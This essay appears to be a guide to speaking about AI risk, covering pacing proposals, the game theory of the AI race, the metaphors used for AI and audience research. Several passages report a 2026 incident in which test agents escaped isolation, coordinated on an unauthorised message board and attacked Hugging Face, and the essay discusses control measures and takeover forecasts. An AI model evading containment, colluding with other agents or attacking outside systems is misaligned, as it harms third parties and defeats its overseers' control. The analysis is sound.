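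The change came in two steps. In June Amodei wanted the government to have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That power would limit what companies release, but they could still develop AI at full speed. In September he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He said two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which made him fear that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. He wrote that in 2023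 such work would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

At the end of November, Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build it first, expected great benefits from it, and believed people could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei changed his mind about slowing down but not about stopping. In January he dismissed a slowdown across all the democracies because autocracies would carry on, but in September he proposed one. The two things that convinced him make a slowdown more desirable, but they don't answer his earlier objection, because neither makes China more likely to join. Zvi Mowshowitz reports on his blog, thezvi, that Amodei responded in November that America has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead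 to take reasonable precautions. That is close to the "slight moderation" of January, with more of the lead used for safety. Someone who had heard only the remark about the train would not have guessed that this option existed.

Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, to separate "infeasible" from "undesirable". If Amodei would favour one, the obstacle is political, and diplomats can work on it. If not, his other reasons are enough for him to oppose a complete pause even if China agreed to one.

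### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. The best evidence for it is how often different people invent the same thing. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both submitted telephone designs to the US patent office on the same day in 1876, so we would surely have telephones even if Bell had given up. Amodei makes this kind of argument when he claims that powerful AI was "probably inevitable" once people had the transistor.

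Parallel invention shows that somebody will probably make a discovery eventually, but not when they will make it or what rules they will have to follow. Engineers could build a supersonic airliner by 1969, but the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, fuel became expensive, and only 14 Concordes entered airline service. Powerful AI may well emerge from the right combination of data and computing power, but that combination costs companies hundreds of billions of dollars, and governments decide who may buy the chips.

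Karpf makes roughly this objection. He writes that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money", and law helps decide where the money is. He blames the present race on a handful of companies competing for customers and investors under hardly any rules, and legislatures can change the rules. In *Tristan Harris and Ted Tremper are WAKING UP Humanity to AI Extinction!*, the podcast host Liron Shapira argues more urgently that "we do have choke points and tools", though probably not for long. Chips are the obvious choke point because a single Dutch company, ASML, has for years supplied the machines that print the most advanced ones.

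Predictions about technology can also help make themselves come true. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and chip makers later used his prediction as a timetable for their research. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie has argued that trends like this last partly because engineers and investors expect them to.

Competition is a better argument for inevitability than the logic of machines. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe suggested that military and economic competition can force societies down a particular path. A society can refuse a powerful technology, but it may then lose to those that adopt it. Amodei's second and third reasons are versions of this argument. It is a serious argument, and it depends on rivals being unable to agree, so the useful evidence is what rivals have agreed on before.

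### Three cases of restraint

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments, such as adding genes from tumour viruses to bacteria, and as far as anyone knows they did. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the moratorium with precautions that depended on how dangerous each experiment seemed. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years as fears faded.

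The pause on recombinant DNA research is the closest match to what Amodei means by pacing. The scientists doing the work warned of the risks, used the time to agree on safeguards and then resumed. But the pause lasted only months, few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public money that a funder could withdraw, and there was hardly any industry yet that could lose profits.

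Human cloning has stayed off limits for decades. After Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning to produce a child. No binding worldwide treaty or US federal law forbids it, yet nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby, even though scientists in China have cloned monkeys. This counts against the idea that people always do whatever is technically possible. But human cloning is easier to forgo than AI, because most people find it repugnant, few would pay for it, and a country that abstains gives up no power.

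Restraint on cloning can also survive a violation, as the taboo on editing babies' genes did. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin babies. Most scientists condemned the work, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. But a company that secretly broke an agreement on superintelligence might do harm that no court could undo.

Nuclear testing is the best match for the rivalry over AI. America, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing late in 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and America followed within weeks. In 1963 the three countries banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests largely because they could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered three. After the treaty, each superpower conducted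 more tests underground than it had conducted in total before. A complete ban followed in 1996. It has never entered into force, but in the 25 years after 1998 only North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons.

Bitter rivals restrained nuclear testing despite its great military value, and it helped that seismometers thousands of kilometres away can detect an underground explosion. Training an AI system produces no seismic signal, but a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city, and inspectors could count its chips. A better training method, however, leaves no trace visible outside the building. The history of test bans also shows why speakers need to say exactly what they want to slow, since the 1963 treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

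Other attempts to hold back a technology have failed. At The Hague in 1899, European powers promised not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and Germany's defenders pointed out that a cylinder is not a projectile. AI combines enormous profits, military value and work that is easy to hide, and none of the three successes had all of these features. The successes refute the claim that nobody can ever hold back a valuable technology, but they don't show whether AI will be held back.

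### The race as a two-player game

Suppose two developers, either companies or countries, must each decide whether to pace or race. The first number in each cell is what you get, and the second is what your rival gets.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You pace | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| You race | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

People who say that nobody can stop the AI race usually have something like the prisoner's dilemma in mind. If your rival slows down, you get 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down too. If your rival races, you get 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing gets you more whatever your rival does, so both sides race, and each ends up with 2 when both could have had 3. Promising to slow down doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

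The payoff of 4 for racing alone is based on the assumption that the lone racer wins something worth having. If a hurried system might escape its own maker's control, that payoff should be lower. If it drops to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same, a player whose rival paces gets 3 by pacing and only 2.5 by racing, so once both sides are pacing, neither has a reason to switch to racing. Both sides racing is also still stable, because a player who paces alone gets only 1. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, describes the same change without numbers in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026). He says the race changes once "the fear of all of us losing" is bigger than "the fear of me losing to you".

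Someone might object that a runaway system would also harm the side that paced. We can model this by subtracting 1.5 from both players' payoffs whenever at least one of them races. A lone racer then gets 2.5, a lone pacer gets −0.5, and two racers get 0.5 each. The same two outcomes are stable, because a player who faces a racer suffers the damage whether they race or pace.

Which of the two outcomes the players reach depends on what each expects of the other. Let p be the chance that your rival paces. Then, with a lone racer's payoff of 2.5 and the other original numbers,

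pacing gives you 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

racing gives you 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Pacing is better only if the other side is more than two-thirds likely to pace. Two sides that would both prefer to pace will therefore race if each thinks the other is only 60 per cent likely to pace. Pacing is harder with more rivals. If five rivals each have a 90 per cent chance of pacing and decide independently, the chance that all five pace is only 59 per cent.

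Verification makes it less risky to trust a rival. Suppose inspectors have an even chance of catching a secret racer early enough for the other side to start racing too, which gives both sides 2. The expected payoff for pacing against a cheat then rises from 1 to 1.5, while the cheat's falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Pacing becomes the better choice once p is above 40 per cent. Inspection can make pacing worthwhile even for players who don't believe in the danger. With the original payoffs, a three-in-four chance of getting caught cuts a lone racer's expected payoff from 4 to 2.5.

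The game leaves out a lot, including that real developers choose repeatedly, can punish one another later, and disagree about the payoffs. Huang, who puts the danger at zero, would keep the 4. But the game shows why the way people talk about the race matters. Speakers can make mutual pacing possible by persuading two governments that a reckless lead is worth little. They can also lower p, and make racing the sensible choice for both, by persuading each government that the other will never slow down. Amodei called belief in doom self-fulfilling, and his remark about the train could be self-fulfilling too.

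### Proposals to pace AI

Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, though some of that coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Third, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, to the extent that it could be verified. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

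Karpf doubts that the evaluators would check much. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the law makes them. Karpf expects evaluators who have a desk at Anthropic but earn a fraction of what its employees do to end up applying for jobs there. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

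In November Amodei asked for legislation with five parts, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
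3. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he proposed no levels.

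In the game's terms, the third part would make cheating easier to detect, and the second and fifth would make it less profitable. All three would apply only to companies under American law.

Anthropic has taken some of these steps by itself. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and it now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help build others, though Amodei describes such measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. A hostile roundup, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), lists these measures alongside Anthropic's other news from that autumn. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's call to slow down, and two more models in November. That month, the evaluator METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. "We called for pacing, not pausing," said Dianne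 Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products. Her distinction is fair, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is pacing itself or racing, because nobody has said how fast is too fast.

### How others responded

OpenAI sounded willing to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had already written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards, and as wanting governments to make international coordination a top priority. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators, but according to Mowshowitz, neither company has fully kept it, because giving evaluators employee-like access exposes trade secrets. Other companies were less receptive. Freedom Bunker reports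 that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told laboratories to police themselves without a cartel. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

The American government has sent mixed signals. In September Donald Trump dismissed pacing with "whoever wins AI, wins", and his adviser David Sacks argued that Amodei had no business running Anthropic if he really believed that AI could end humanity. Later that month the White House and leading companies signed a voluntary accord in which, Amodei says, they advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. In Congress, Sanders and Casar want much more. Sanders said that a driver racing towards a cliff does not "just ease up on the gas pedal". Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams.

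Several specialists also consider Amodei's outline too weak. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that regulators don't know how to judge a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval could give dangerous work official backing. Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked much of the essay but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have restricted the government's power to block models. From the opposite side, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complained that Amodei's plan for misaligned machines did not account for misaligned officials with power over them.

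China and the United States have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could prevent a misunderstanding but does not slow development. Chinese laboratories released new flagship models nearly every month of 2026, and according to Freedom Bunker, one released in November came within a point of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, so a mandatory 90-day wait before using each new model to help build the next would use up a good part of that lead.

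Others would start with China instead of leaving it until last. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement under which a coalition led by America and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, while people kept the AI they already have. They make verification central because the parties do not trust each other. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends borrowing methods that arms-control negotiators designed for rivals, and having systems certified by a body with wider legitimacy than a club of democracies. Neither these proposals nor Amodei's January argument shows whether China would agree.

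### Alone, together or not at all

"You can't stop it" can mean three things, and a speaker should choose one of them.

A company can say that AI development is hard to stop alone: "If we stopped tomorrow, our rivals would carry on, and in a few months they would be where we are now." The evidence for this is good, because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. This is a reason for rules that bind every company, so it is a poor excuse for lobbying against them. A company can still slow down a little on its own, as Anthropic's six-week delay shows.

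A speaker who means that AI is hard to stop because countries would have to act together can say, "Slowing AI down worldwide would take an agreement between America and China that each could check, and they don't have one." This is true as of the end of 2026. The speaker should then explain what makes an agreement hard, because a shortage of trust and a shortage of inspectors have different remedies. It also helps to say whether "stop" means a ban, a pause or a slower pace, because many people who think a ban is hopeless would support a pause.

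Nobody has shown that AI development is impossible to stop, as in "Somebody will build it whatever governments do." That would mean ruling out every treaty, law, chip shortage and change of mind after an accident. Someone who only doubts that governments will act can say so and give odds.

Amodei's remark about the train is true of a company acting alone, but it is misleading when applied to all the companies together. Someone who shares his view could say, "If my company tried to stop AI development alone, it would lose out to its competitors and development would continue. The companies and governments behind it could slow it down together, but each would need to see that the others were slowing down too."

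## Choosing words, comparisons and examples

Amodei's essay explained at length why he thought nobody could stop AI, but yomoyomo remembered the remark about the train. People keep repeating a vivid image after forgetting the argument around it, and they seldom repeat the conditions. Before using an image, a speaker should know what it adds to the claim.

### Demons, gods and alien minds

In October 2014 Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He had in mind the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control what he calls up, and turns out to be wrong. The image contains an argument, since people who build a powerful system may well overrate their control of it. But a demon is malicious before anyone summons it, and the usual case for misalignment needs no malice. One fool can also summon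 a demon in an evening, while a large company needs months to train a leading model. Musk asked for regulatory oversight on the same occasion, which makes a duller quotation. (The next year he helped to found OpenAI.)

The investor Ian Hogarth used the term "God-like AI" in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, published in the Financial Times in April 2023, because he thought "AGI" did not capture the enormity of the technology. He defined it as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. Readers can examine each part of that definition more easily than the label "God-like", which suggests unlimited power even though any computer needs chips, electricity and funding. The label also suits people who think the warnings are hype. Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*,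 describes billionaires who claim to be building a "godlike" superintelligence that will save or destroy humanity, and asks whether the story is a marketing scheme.

Promoters talk this way too. Sam Altman told the Financial Times in November 2023 that ChatGPT and OpenAI's other offerings were only channels to its one real product, "magic intelligence in the sky". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), called AI "our Philosopher's Stone", the substance that alchemists hoped would turn lead into gold. On thezvi, Mowshowitz called this the most quasi-religious statement he had seen lately, and pointed out that it came from a man he blames for much of the backlash against AI safety.

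Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI explains the phrase "alien mind" in *An Alien Mind* (2026), where he says that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times and get a system nobody can fully describe. He infers that people cannot assume it will hold human principles by default, or carry them over to new situations as a person would. It also doesn't have to match people at everything to become very useful or very dangerous. "Alien" is a fair summary of this strangeness, but aliens come from somewhere else, uninvited, whereas companies build these systems on purpose and train them on human writing.

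| Phrase | What the image adds | What literal wording would keep |
|---|---|---|
| "Summoning the demon" | Malice, and a single reckless act | The people who build this may be wrong to think they can control it |
| "God-like AI" | Power without limit, and perhaps a reason to worship | A system that could outperform people at most intellectual work and act without supervision |
| "Magic intelligence in the sky" | Something free of effort, cost and location | AI models that run in data centres and that customers reach over the internet |
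| "Our Philosopher's Stone" | Boundless wealth from a secret recipe | A technology that could make many goods and services much cheaper |
| "An alien mind" | A visitor that nobody made | A system that may not apply human principles as a person would, because training is unlike a human upbringing |

Without the imagery, Musk's and Pachocki's phrases are still warnings, while Altman's is a description of a business. Some images are worth keeping. Amodei and Pachocki both say that developers grow an AI system more than they build it, and this comparison helps because it explains why a system can surprise its developers.

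Mowshowitz objects that a true description of powerful AI will sound like science fiction whatever words the speaker picks. He also finds it ironic that Amodei complains of religious language when his own company is called Anthropic and his essay opens with a scene from the film *Contact*. Mowshowitz is right that a speaker can't make the subject ordinary, but a speaker can still describe a strange idea in plain terms. When Arthur C. Clarke proposed communications satellites in 1945, twelve years before the first satellite was launched, he gave the radius of the orbit as 42,000 kilometres. Engineers could check that figure even if the proposal sounded to them like science fiction.

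### A country, a plague, a power station and a bridge

A comparison implies more than a single word does. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found people arguing over whether experts design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge as developers add computing power, whether AI is a tool or something more like a person, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. An effective comparison tends to imply an answer to all three questions at once, so a listener who accepts it may accept a policy without noticing.

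Amodei's favourite comparison for powerful AI is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks the reader to imagine being national security adviser to a major state when, around 2027, 50 million people appear somewhere in the world, each more capable than any Nobel prizewinner or statesman and able to act ten times as fast as anyone else. The adviser would want to know whether they are hostile, whom they obey, and what would happen to everyone else's jobs even if they were peaceful. Amodei thinks a competent official would report this as "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century".

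The comparison to a country of geniuses explains scale and speed very well. It also answers the objection that software has no hands, since people already do a lot of work for others they have never met. Amodei concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because the geniuses' motives could be anything from completely obedient to alien. He says less about a bigger difference, which is that this country, unlike a real one, would appear suddenly and have an owner who rents out the AIs by the hour and pays for their electricity. Mowshowitz thinks the comparison is also too mild, because the geniuses would immediately start making better AI, and the adviser would not have years to study a stable country.

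An adviser, who reports to a head of state and not to the voters, thinks of remedies in terms of export controls, intelligence work and secrecy. Timnit Gebru, the critic of TESCREAL, objects to this approach. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she fears that if AI is seen only as a security issue, officials can take decisions about it out of public debate.

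The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement compared the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison shows officials how seriously to take the subject and reminds them that governments already spend money on disasters that may never come. It doesn't explain how AI could cause a disaster, which was probably part of its appeal, since hundreds of people could sign the statement without agreeing on an explanation. The comparison also leaves out that, unlike pandemics or nuclear war, AI is something people want and pay for.

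The two comparisons also suggest different remedies. Scientists fight a pandemic by publishing what they know about the virus as fast as possible, while governments limit nuclear weapons by keeping designs secret and counting warheads. A speaker who worries that anyone will be able to copy a dangerous model is thinking of something like a pathogen. One who worries about a few states with enormous data centres is thinking of something closer to nuclear arms and should say so, because the statement's phrase "a global priority" could mean anything from a research grant to a ban.

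Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject comparing AI to either a plague or a country. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares it to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. The phrase is meant as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. The prediction depends on the difference between inventing a technology and using it. Factories took nearly forty years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to rearrange the whole building, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and banks to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes could have serious consequences. They think people can keep control in the meantime by fairly ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system no more access than its task requires. They want governments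 to make society resilient to failures, and they oppose policies that try to confine AI to a few trusted organizations because they think this would concentrate power. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

This is the best of the four comparisons for explaining why a startling test result may change very little in a hospital next year. But an AI system, unlike electricity, can look for ways around its safeguards. Slow adoption also protects people only from harms that come from adoption, and the attack on Hugging Face came out of a company's own testing, before any customer had bought anything. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that people contained the attack, that the damage was small, and that they recommended tighter limits on access.

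Gebru compares AI to a bridge. In remarks that yomoyomo translates, she says that when a bridge collapses, people ask who built such a weak bridge and whether the builder had the permits and passed the inspections, not whether the bridge was ethical or conscious, or why it decided to fall. NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today’s harms* (2026) summarizes her point as responsibility staying with humans. She makes the same complaint in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), where she says that executives market their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She adds that they lobby to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws.

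Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere* collects newspaper headlines about Hugging Face in which OpenAI's models "went rogue" or "escaped containment", and argues that such language treats a product that people designed as a force that emerged on its own. Headlines about a bridge collapse would be unlikely to describe the bridge this way.

People can support permits, inspections and lawsuits without believing in superintelligence. The bridge comparison is incomplete, though, because bridges fail when they are too weak, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous because they were good at breaking into things. An inspector who looked only for "faulty, unreliable systems" could have passed them. Liability also works badly for the largest harms. Nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, and even in a smaller disaster, a company worth $50 billion can't pay more than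 that, so it has no financial reason to care whether an accident does $50 billion or $500 billion in damage.

Gebru's question is still the right place to start when something has already happened, because it has an answer that somebody has to give. A speaker can answer it and add what the bridge comparison leaves out in the same sentence: "The company trained these agents to find ways into computers, and then failed to keep them in." The "country of geniuses" comparison is more useful for imagining systems nobody has built yet, provided the speaker mentions who would own them.

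### Whether moderate language misleads

So far this advice has mostly been to use milder language. Some of the people most worried about AI think the language is already too mild. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei writes of "autonomy" where he could write "AI takeover" or "everyone dies". He argues that "at some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying", because many people would rather not listen and a mild word makes it easy for them not to.

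He is right about the label. Someone who saw only the heading "Autonomy risks" might expect a discussion of self-driving cars. But he is less fair to the essay. Under that heading, Amodei says that a country of AI geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, and describes several ways in which a model might come to think it should exterminate humanity. Far more people see headings and summaries than read the pages under them, so a writer should put the frightening part in the heading and summary.

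Harlan Stewart objects that Amodei criticises opponents without naming them, which is also a problem of candour. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Stewart says the AI industry has used this messaging strategy for two years, with companies painting their critics as "crazy weirdos" while remaining able to deny that they meant any particular one. Because Amodei doesn't name the "least sensible voices", readers can't look up what they said or check whether they included the more careful pessimists, and nobody is in a position to reply.

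The most serious accusation came from Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) reproduces the statement he made when he resigned in September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He denied that the talk of danger was a marketing stunt. If anything, he said, many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he hears the same people express fear in private.

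If that is true, the public has been getting a weaker warning than the insiders give one another. Coxon names nobody, so outsiders can't check it. Evan Hubinger's post soon afterwards, which gave a figure of ">10%", does suggest that at least one senior person held stronger views than the company usually expressed in public. But people also say things over dinner that they would later take back, and a considered public statement can be milder because it is more accurate. Plain speaking also did not win Coxon everyone's trust. Solnit reports that some people distrust the industry so much that they took his resignation for a publicity stunt.

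Blunter wording can also change a claim when it seems only to clarify it. A LessWrong post, *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, restates the points of Pachocki's essay more plainly. Pachocki wrote of his "strong expectation" that the current pace of progress *could* be sustained into recursive self-improvement, and he described what the next few years would look like if development continues on its current path. In the restatement, he expects recursive self-improvement in a few years. His "I am concerned no one is prepared" becomes the statement that no one is prepared. The restatement is roughly right and easier to remember, but Pachocki left open the possibility that companies and governments would choose another path, and his essay asks them to do so.

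Restrained wording can be more accurate as well as more polite. "Everyone dies" is narrower than "autonomy risks", because a misaligned system might wreck the internet, or take control and leave people alive. Someone who puts extinction at 10 per cent and announces that everyone will die misleads the audience at least as badly as someone who speaks only vaguely of autonomy. Restraint also keeps stronger words available for later. Someone who called a chatbot an existential emergency in 2023 had none left for a swarm of agents in 2026. Amodei favours restraint because he thinks extreme language produced a backlash. Mowshowitz blames the backlash mainly on powerful economic interests, whose own talk he considers far more sensational, and says most of the people giving warnings were extraordinarily restrained. If he is right, softer words would not have prevented it.

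These are all reasons to choose accurate words and a steady tone, but they don't justify misleading the listener about how bad things could get. A doctor can say "This may kill you" quietly, and the patient will still understand the danger.

Restrained wording becomes concealment if listeners would be surprised to learn what the speaker believes. A speaker can test for this by imagining that, after the talk, the audience reads the speaker's honest answers about the worst outcome they take seriously and how likely they think it is. An executive who spoke of "managing autonomy risks" but privately puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent fails this test, as does a campaigner who shouted that we are all going to die but privately puts the chance at 2 per cent.

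A warning in ordinary words can still mislead listeners if it leaves out what the speaker fears most. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, whom yomoyomo quotes, dismisses stories of AI wiping out humanity. She expects organised criminals to use armies of AI agents to empty bank accounts, and predicts that within two years banks will disconnect from the internet and customers will have to walk in for their cash. That forecast is alarming, but it matches her beliefs, so her listeners won't later discover that she feared something worse. If Hubinger gave the same speech, his listeners would wrongly conclude that bank fraud was the worst thing he feared.

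The test measures only honesty, so Yudkowsky passes it easily whether or not he is right. The result also depends on the listener. A colleague who knows the jargon will understand what the speaker fears from "loss of control", but a voter may think of a factory robot, so the test is more useful with someone outside the field. Speakers also don't have to put their whole view of AI into every speech. An expert whom a committee has invited to discuss bank fraud can discuss bank fraud, as long as she mentions in one sentence that something else worries her more.

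### One incident told three ways

The July attack on Hugging Face has now been through a great many retellings. The outline comes from two reports of August 2026, OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*:

- OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. From 11 to 13 July some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company outside the test that hosts AI models and data.
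- Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely culprits, and moved to contain them.
- METR counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
- In METR's judgement the agents seemed to want mainly to find out how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

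Pachocki adds that the agents kept to one limit, not manipulating people into helping them, but broke others. Amodei says nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

Here is the incident as prophecy:

> "In July the machines awoke. A thousand minds, which their makers had sealed apart, found one another in the dark and rose as one. They laid down their lives for the swarm. This was the sign. The next swarm will take the internet, and after that it will come for us, and no wall will hold."

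The writer has removed every person except the "makers", so there is nobody to question. The writer gives the agents a birth, a brotherhood and a martyrdom, but leaves out their interest in a scoring system because it would not suit the tone. The writer also presents a possible future as certain, and proposes no action because, if the passage were right, none would help.

Real retellings come surprisingly close to this. Hedges, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, tells his listeners to think of the agents as "AI brains" that "broke out of their containers, colluding in secret". He also says that the swarm developed its own goals rather than those assigned to it. That is at best half true if the agents were trying to work out how the test would score them, because the test itself invited that aim. Even Amodei, who asked others for sobriety, calls the agents a "fanatically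 devoted collective" that went about "sacrificing themselves for the success of the group". Presumably he means that some agents gave up their own results to help the rest, which is remarkable and can be described without calling them fanatical.

Now as reassurance:

> "In July a routine security exercise briefly went beyond its intended scope, and some automated tools contacted another company's systems. No one was hurt, the financial impact was minimal, and the tools did not break the rule against deceiving people. OpenAI identified the issue, contained it and published a full report, which is how engineering improves."

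This passage gives the reader a false picture, even though nearly every statement in it is defensible. The writer uses "some automated tools" for about 700 agents and "made contact" for an attack. The writer mentions the limit that the agents kept but none of those they broke, and leaves out the forbidden message board, which was the most surprising part because OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. The writer also says that OpenAI identified the issue, but not that it did so a week after the attack ended, or that the victim had spoken first.

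The sober version might go like this:

> "In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into computers. It meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 attacked another company, Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. More capable agents that behaved like this could do much more harm. Before any company runs such a test, an outside inspector should confirm that the agents can't get out, and someone should be watching in case they do."

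OpenAI is the subject of three of these sentences, which answers Gebru's question. The passage includes both the small damage and the broken isolation, so the reader can decide which matters more. The only claim about the future uses "could". The speaker asks for an inspector and a watchman because isolation and monitoring failed.

A larger request would need more evidence. Someone who wants laws to slow AI down can begin with this incident, but must also argue that capabilities are rising faster than safeguards. Amodei does this with his prediction about a swarm that takes over the internet, and a speaker who borrows it should present it as his forecast. Someone who wants a legal deadline for telling victims should instead use an example yomoyomo mentions, in which OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health insurance site and the notification came 84 days later.

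For some speakers, the sober version still fails the test of surprise. If Hubinger stopped there, his audience would think he feared only a worse burglary. He would have to add something like, "I also think that agents far more capable than these could take control from people for good, or kill us. This attack doesn't prove that, but it is one reason I worry about it."

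## How audiences respond to different warnings

A speaker who warns that AI might kill everyone, as Hubinger did, may lose the audience. Amodei thinks extreme warnings provoke a backlash. Other critics say that fear makes people feel helpless, or that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Researchers can test these claims about how people behave, but they have tested some much better than others.

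### A blunt warning at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He made his case for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Kestin raised objections he had collected beforehand, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares what people thought before and after the event.

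Kestin and Soares asked people to choose one of seven ranges for how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, which they report as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent.

That makes the change look larger than it was. The middle ranges are 20 points wide, so the median had to either stay where it was or jump. The mean, with each range counted at its midpoint, rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one. Those who knew least about the subject moved most:

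| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all. The drop among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance.)

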